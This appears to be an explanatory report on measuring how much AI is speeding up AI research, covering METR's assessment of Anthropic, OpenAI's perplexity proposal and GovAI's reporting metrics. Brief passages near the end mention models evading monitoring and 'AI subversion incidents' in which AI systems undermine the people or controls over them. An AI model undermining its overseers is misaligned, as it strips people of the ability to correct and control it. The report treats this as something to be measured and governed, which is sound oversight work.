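Computing power was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR looked at the computing power used for training and was confident that its growth had not sped up. That rules out larger training runs as the explanation, but computing power for experiments is a separate input, and Tadepalli argues that it accounts for much of Anthropic's acceleration.

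Staff numbers are the other main candidate. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff reached no consensus.

METR had no decisive evidence either. It thought that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This figure is an informed judgment, not a calculation, and there was no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against. The AI was also mostly helping researchers. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described "signs of life".

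From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Crediting AI with 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar figure, 2^0.8, or 1.74, and leaves a factor of 1.15 for everything else. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that figures like these understate how much AI helps researchers, because AI doesn't directly give a company more chips or data, and because the easiest discoveries come first. Greenblatt's formula for labor and computing power also gives a higher figure for researchers. If AI made research 1.74 times as fast, the formula implies a researcher uplift of about 2.7, close to Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 from code counts in the second quarter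 of 2026.

The uplift would have to be higher if faster research sped up only the two-thirds of AI progress that Greenblatt attributes to better algorithms. To make overall progress 1.74 times as fast, research would then have to be about 2.1 times as fast, which would require an uplift of about 3.9.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own speedup, reaching 12x in October, in informal Slack polls answered with emoji. By Greenblatt's formula, a true 12x uplift would make research about 3.9 times as fast, compared with METR's estimate of roughly twice as fast. METR gave the polls little weight because respondents had put little thought into their answers.

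### What readers can check

Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and mark where they mattered. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need these data to test the 80% figure.

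Outsiders can therefore check the public part of the index calculation but not the attribution to AI. Seeing the redacted evidence might not be enough to check the attribution, since METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

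METR disclosed several facts that affect how much to trust that judgment. It took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyze data. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

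The team does not seem to have found what it was looking for. Mowshowitz writes that METR had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone other than METR examine the full evidence.

### Anthropic's statements on a doubling

In April 2026 Anthropic said its progress was "well short" of a lasting doubling in pace caused by AI. It added that the gains were more in engineering than in research judgment. Kwa notes that Anthropic did not publish the method behind this statement.

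METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which used a staff survey to argue that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey was weak evidence for it, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it.

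By August, Anthropic was much closer to reporting a doubling. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company said in its public risk report that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Brinsa describes a private version of the report in which the central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated a figure of 1.97x from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

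| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public | April 2026 | Overall progress with and without AI's effect | "well short" of 2x |
| Anthropic, public | August 2026 | Research with AI and without it | below 2x |
| Anthropic, private | August 2026 | The same | just below 2x |
| METR | October 2026 | Progress on well-specified tasks now and before October 2025 | about 2x |
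| Lifland and colleagues | October 2026 | The part of METR's estimate due to AI | about 1.7x |

The difference between April and October is partly due to the several stronger models that Anthropic's staff gained in between, and partly due to definitions. METR's 2x includes gains from every cause, while Anthropic's April statement covers only gains from AI, for which the matching figure is about 1.7x. METR's estimate is therefore consistent with the view that AI alone had not doubled the pace.

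Comparing with the past also differs from comparing with a world without AI, because progress without AI would have slowed if ideas get harder to find. Suppose it would have fallen to 90% of its old pace by now. Progress at twice the old pace would then be 2.2 times what it would have been without any of the recent changes.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that to meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Because the policy requires only plausible attribution, METR's 80% figure need not be certain, and AI need not account for the full doubling. The case would be weaker if Anthropic's fastest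 earlier stretch was faster than its average from March 2024 to October 2025.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### The index as a measure of quality

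Unlike a count of a company's code, an index based on its models' benchmark scores doesn't rise with padded code or with experiments that don't improve the models. The choice of benchmarks still determines how much weight each kind of improvement gets.

The AECI covers tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. Improvement on these tasks may not carry over to open-ended work, where models still made poor choices in METR's tests. A company whose models improved only on the checkable tasks would see its index rise as fast as one whose models improved at both kinds of work.

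*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also raises the possibility that Anthropic optimizes for its internal benchmarks, so that its own index runs higher than Epoch AI's. If this tuning raised every model's score by five points, it would not affect the acceleration, because the rate of increase would stay the same. It would produce a false speedup only if it had increased since October 2025. It may have increased, and EconoTimes reports that METR lists overfitting to benchmarks among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

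The most basic problem is that equal steps on the index may not mean equal progress. Nobody observes capability directly, so the distance between two scores depends on the assumed curve. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, an acceleration of 1.9x. The true acceleration would be 1.14x if each later point stood for only 60% as much progress as an earlier one, and 2.85x if each stood for 50% more.

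METR ran into this problem with the real data. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmarks' tasks are gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted about equally well. It is therefore impossible to tell from the models' scores alone whether progress has barely sped up or almost tripled its pace. This is the best argument against treating 1.9x as a measurement. The best reply is that nearly every set of assumptions gives some acceleration, and that METR also saw internal data that did not depend on the index.

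Measuring output by revenue avoids having to choose a curve, because customers decide what a better model is worth to them. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, which would happen even if neither company's growth rate had changed. Revenue also depends on prices and competition, so it is a poor measure of research over a single year.

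### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI proposed a different measure in November 2026 that doesn't use benchmarks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published how well OpenAI's models had predicted text since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. The model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

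Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on "common limits" based partly on loss, and to cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has some advantages for this purpose, since it doesn't depend on which benchmarks are popular, and text doesn't run out of hard-to-predict passages as quickly as a benchmark runs out of hard questions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Cotra called loss a natural metric to track.

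OpenAI's figures show very uneven progress. GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, but predictions then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz takes this as further evidence that progress is accelerating. But the pattern may partly come from measurement, as Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, cautioned. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

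Changes in how models divide text into tokens can also distort the comparison. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 1 and 1.25.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The Japanese site oaoage lists examples from Kaplan's reply:

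| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, meaning they predicted text equally well, but their index scores were 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. If we judged OpenAI's research by loss alone, we would miss most of its progress between 2023 and late 2025.

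Kaplan also argues that companies could alter the measured loss by changing their training data or the format of the test. A limit on loss would then push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

OpenAI has some evidence that effort moves around restrictions in this way. In August it limited work on its Astra models for security reasons, and within a week the computing power allocated to them in one set of training work fell by 59.2%. OpenAI found that more work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. This work shifted between models rather than between kinds of training, but the researchers had the same incentive to use whatever the rules still allowed.

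Each company measures loss with its own code, so Kaplan says only the slopes of the curves are comparable. He proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together they would reflect gains that loss doesn't measure, but METR could estimate the speedup in AI research only within a wide range.

### What companies could report

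In work from the research organization GovAI, Chan and colleagues propose records that would narrow such ranges. The spending and computing records described earlier, along with staff numbers, would help separate the causes of faster progress, and Chan and colleagues consider them fairly easy to collect. They also suggest staff surveys and tests of AI on research tasks, which could show whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. The check that Anthropic dropped during METR's visit would have supplied some of this information.

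Their other main concern is human oversight, which they define as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much people achieve. Suppose a laboratory needs 1,000 hours of review a month and does 900. If AI triples the work to check and better tools let people check twice as much, the gap grows from 100 hours' worth of review to 1,200.

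AI could also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, people can monitor them continuously in ways that human employees would not accept, and time saved on code can go into review. But researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. Five of the proposed metrics bear directly on this:

| Metric | What it would record | Effort to collect |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far companies rely on AI for important choices | Low |
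| Researcher time allocation | How much time people spend on each activity, including review | Low |
| AI permission lists | What AI systems may do | Low |
| AI subversion incidents | Cases in which AI systems undermine the people or controls over them | Medium |
| Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Faults that reviewers caught or missed | High |

Chan and colleagues advise reading the metrics together. For example, if a company relies on AI for more important decisions while finding more defects in its AI's work, it has a serious problem, even if neither change would be alarming alone. Because some of the figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence and perhaps publish industry totals.

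Anthropic has begun to report some similar figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk staff, so they can check the numbers.

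The easiest oversight metrics to collect mostly describe inputs and rules. Time spent on review can rise while more faults get through, just as a company can write more code without producing more research. Retrospectives would show whether review works, but they require someone to go back through finished research and find the mistakes that everyone missed.
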